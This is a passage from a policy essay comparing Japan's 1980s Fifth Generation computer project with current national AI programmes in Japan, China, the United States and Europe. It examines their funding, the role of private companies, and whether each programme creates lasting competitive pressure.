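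Callon reached much the same conclusion from his interviews with officials and companies. Tomabechi's other criticism, that ICOT should have chosen Lisp over Prolog, is weaker, because American companies built special machines for Lisp and they failed too. He also seems to misremember the budget, which he gives as 10 billion to 15 billion yen a year, when it peaked at 7.2 billion.

He asks how much of a "domestic" AI system has to be Japanese, which is a useful question about today's projects. Noetra's model will be Japanese but will run on foreign GPUs. The research company IDC, in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), calls this a sovereignty "built on dependence". Rapidus could eventually reduce that dependence, but Noetra has to buy chips before Rapidus can make any.

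However well ICOT's logic programs had worked, the Fifth Generation project would very probably not have given the world AI 30 years earlier. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of data, and neither the data nor the computing power existed in 1992. A few people are more optimistic, and the magazine Tokyo Weekender has suggested that AI would have arrived that much sooner if the project had succeeded.

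### China, the United States and Europe

China's State Council published its main AI plan in 2017. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major advances by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 863 Program had chosen particular fields of research, but the newer policy is at least as concerned with getting AI used. A 2025 initiative called AI Plus aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 90 percent of their potential users by 2030. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through the economy, this goal matters more than the race to build the best model.

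The Chinese state supports AI through many separate funds. The third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, started in 2024, and a national AI fund worth 60 billion yuan started in January 2025. Local governments have their own funds and subsidise computing power. Companies choose most of their technical methods themselves. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund, and no ministry had picked it to lead the field.

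In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The United States had no such programme at the time. The commission compared its proposal to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but it wanted the government to give long contracts to the leading AI and data centre companies, so the programme would still have relied on private developers.

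President Donald Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, but for a different purpose. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to develop AI for research. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. The department soon announced more than $320 million in related funding and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia and OpenAI. The mission is closer to the high-performance computing effort of the early 1990s than to Strategic Computing, because it is meant to give scientists better tools and does not promise machine intelligence as an end in itself.

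The European Union is concentrating on computing centres. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a fund of €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Private investors are supposed to pay most of the cost. A gigafactory could train almost any kind of model, so the Union does not have to choose one, but the plan depends on European companies wanting to use that much computing power.

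| Programme | Goal | Public money | Who chooses the technical route | Condition for more money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra | a Japanese model for robots and factories | up to 1 trillion yen over five years | Noetra, within METI's targets | yearly review by outside experts |
| Rapidus | 2-nanometre chips from fiscal 2027 | 2.6 trillion yen | Rapidus, with IBM's technology | approval of its plans and budgets |
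| China's AI plans | world leadership by 2030 and wide use | many funds, with no single total | mostly companies, within state priorities | differs between funds |
| Genesis Mission | faster scientific research | more than $320 million at the start | the Department of Energy, with companies | yearly votes in Congress |
| EU gigafactories | large computing centres in Europe | a minority of about €20 billion | the companies that build and use them | winning bids and private investment |

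### Who sets the pace

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on equipment and buildings, mostly for AI. At that rate, about $1.8 billion a day, they would spend Noetra's original maximum of 1 trillion yen in less than four days and the €20 billion proposed for Europe's gigafactories in about 13 days. Microsoft has announced an investment of 1.6 trillion yen in Japan alone, which is also more than Noetra's original maximum.

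The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because the four companies are also paying for data centres that serve hundreds of millions of customers. But it shows how much has changed since the 1980s, when the American and Japanese governments spent similar amounts on experimental parallel computers and either could hope to build one of the most powerful machines of its kind. A government that wants to train a leading model today has to compete with companies that spend more in a month than most states could justify spending in a decade.

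The balance between state and private spending is less clear in China. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than the entire third national chip fund. But Bank of America estimated that government programmes would supply up to 400 billion yuan of the 600 billion to 700 billion that China would invest in AI in 2025. If that is right, the state was spending more than the large internet companies. Even so, the state did not decide which models succeeded. The best-known Chinese models came from firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were competing for users and trying to match American products.

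Private companies therefore set the pace of model development in both countries, and governments mostly influence how fast the companies can go. They can restrict chip exports, speed up permits for power stations or buy AI for the armed forces. Japan and Europe are trying to catch up with companies that are largely foreign, so their governments are trying to speed up development at home.

### Is the pressure lasting?

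The table applies the three signs of sustained pressure to each programme.

| Programme | Renewed after the first funding cycle | Deadline brought forward | Rivals still adjusting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra | too early, first contract ends in March 2028 | no | no sign so far |
| Rapidus | yes, several times | no | little sign |
| China's AI plans | yes | no, the main goal is still 2030 | yes, especially the United States |
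| Genesis Mission | too early | too early | too early |
| EU gigafactories | too early | no, the formal call for bids slipped | no sign so far |

Only China's programme clearly meets the test for a lasting effect on a rival. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has repeatedly revised the rules. China has responded by putting more money into its own chip industry. This exchange has lasted longer than any the Fifth Generation caused, since DARPA had stopped responding to ICOT within about four years. But American officials are also worried about Chinese companies and the Chinese army, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction the state's AI plans caused.

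The restrictions also show that the pressure of a race can lead a government to slow its rival instead of speeding up its own work. The United States could not have slowed ICOT as easily, because Japan was an ally and made many of the world's best chips itself.

Japan has renewed its funding for Rapidus, but this may be more because abandoning a half-built factory would be expensive than because of a technology race. Europe's gigafactories have fallen behind schedule, as ESPRIT's second phase did.

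Congress eased antitrust law in 1984 so that American firms could work together against Japanese competition, whereas in 2026 AI companies discussed antitrust relief so that they could coordinate on safety. During the Fifth Generation project, companies were trying to go faster, and the warnings about dangerous machines came from outside groups such as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

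### Accelerant or too slow to matter?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and might provoke it to sabotage the work. Tomabechi believes the Fifth Generation had a similar but milder effect, frightening the United States and Europe into starting large programmes of their own. The archives support him up to a point, since the American and British governments both reacted to the Japanese plan.

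That mechanism works only when a state's plan looks like a real threat. An American project with the leading companies behind it would qualify, and so might a Chinese one. Noetra probably would not, because its government describes it as an attempt to catch up. Japan's and Europe's programmes are mostly a result of the present race and are unlikely to speed it up much.

These programmes look too slow on their own timetables. Noetra plans a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, while American companies were already selling models that could work with text, images and speech in 2024. This delay would be enough to condemn the project if its purpose were to lead the field.

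NEDO gives a different reason for the project. It warns in its plan that foreign export controls could change Japan's access to general-purpose models, and that developers abroad may not share Japan's interest in saving energy. It also wants manufacturers to be able to use their factory data without giving up control of it. On this view, Noetra is a kind of insurance, because a model two years behind the best could be worth having if the best became unavailable.

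The value of that insurance depends on what Japanese companies could use instead. They can keep using any open model they have already downloaded, and can run it on their own computers without sending data abroad. They could lose access to later versions, however, and a country without experienced developers would struggle to make its own improvements. The strongest reason for Noetra may therefore be the engineers it trains. Reviewers said the same of ICOT, but its engineers returned to companies that had little use for KL1, whereas Noetra's will be working with methods and hardware that their employers already use.
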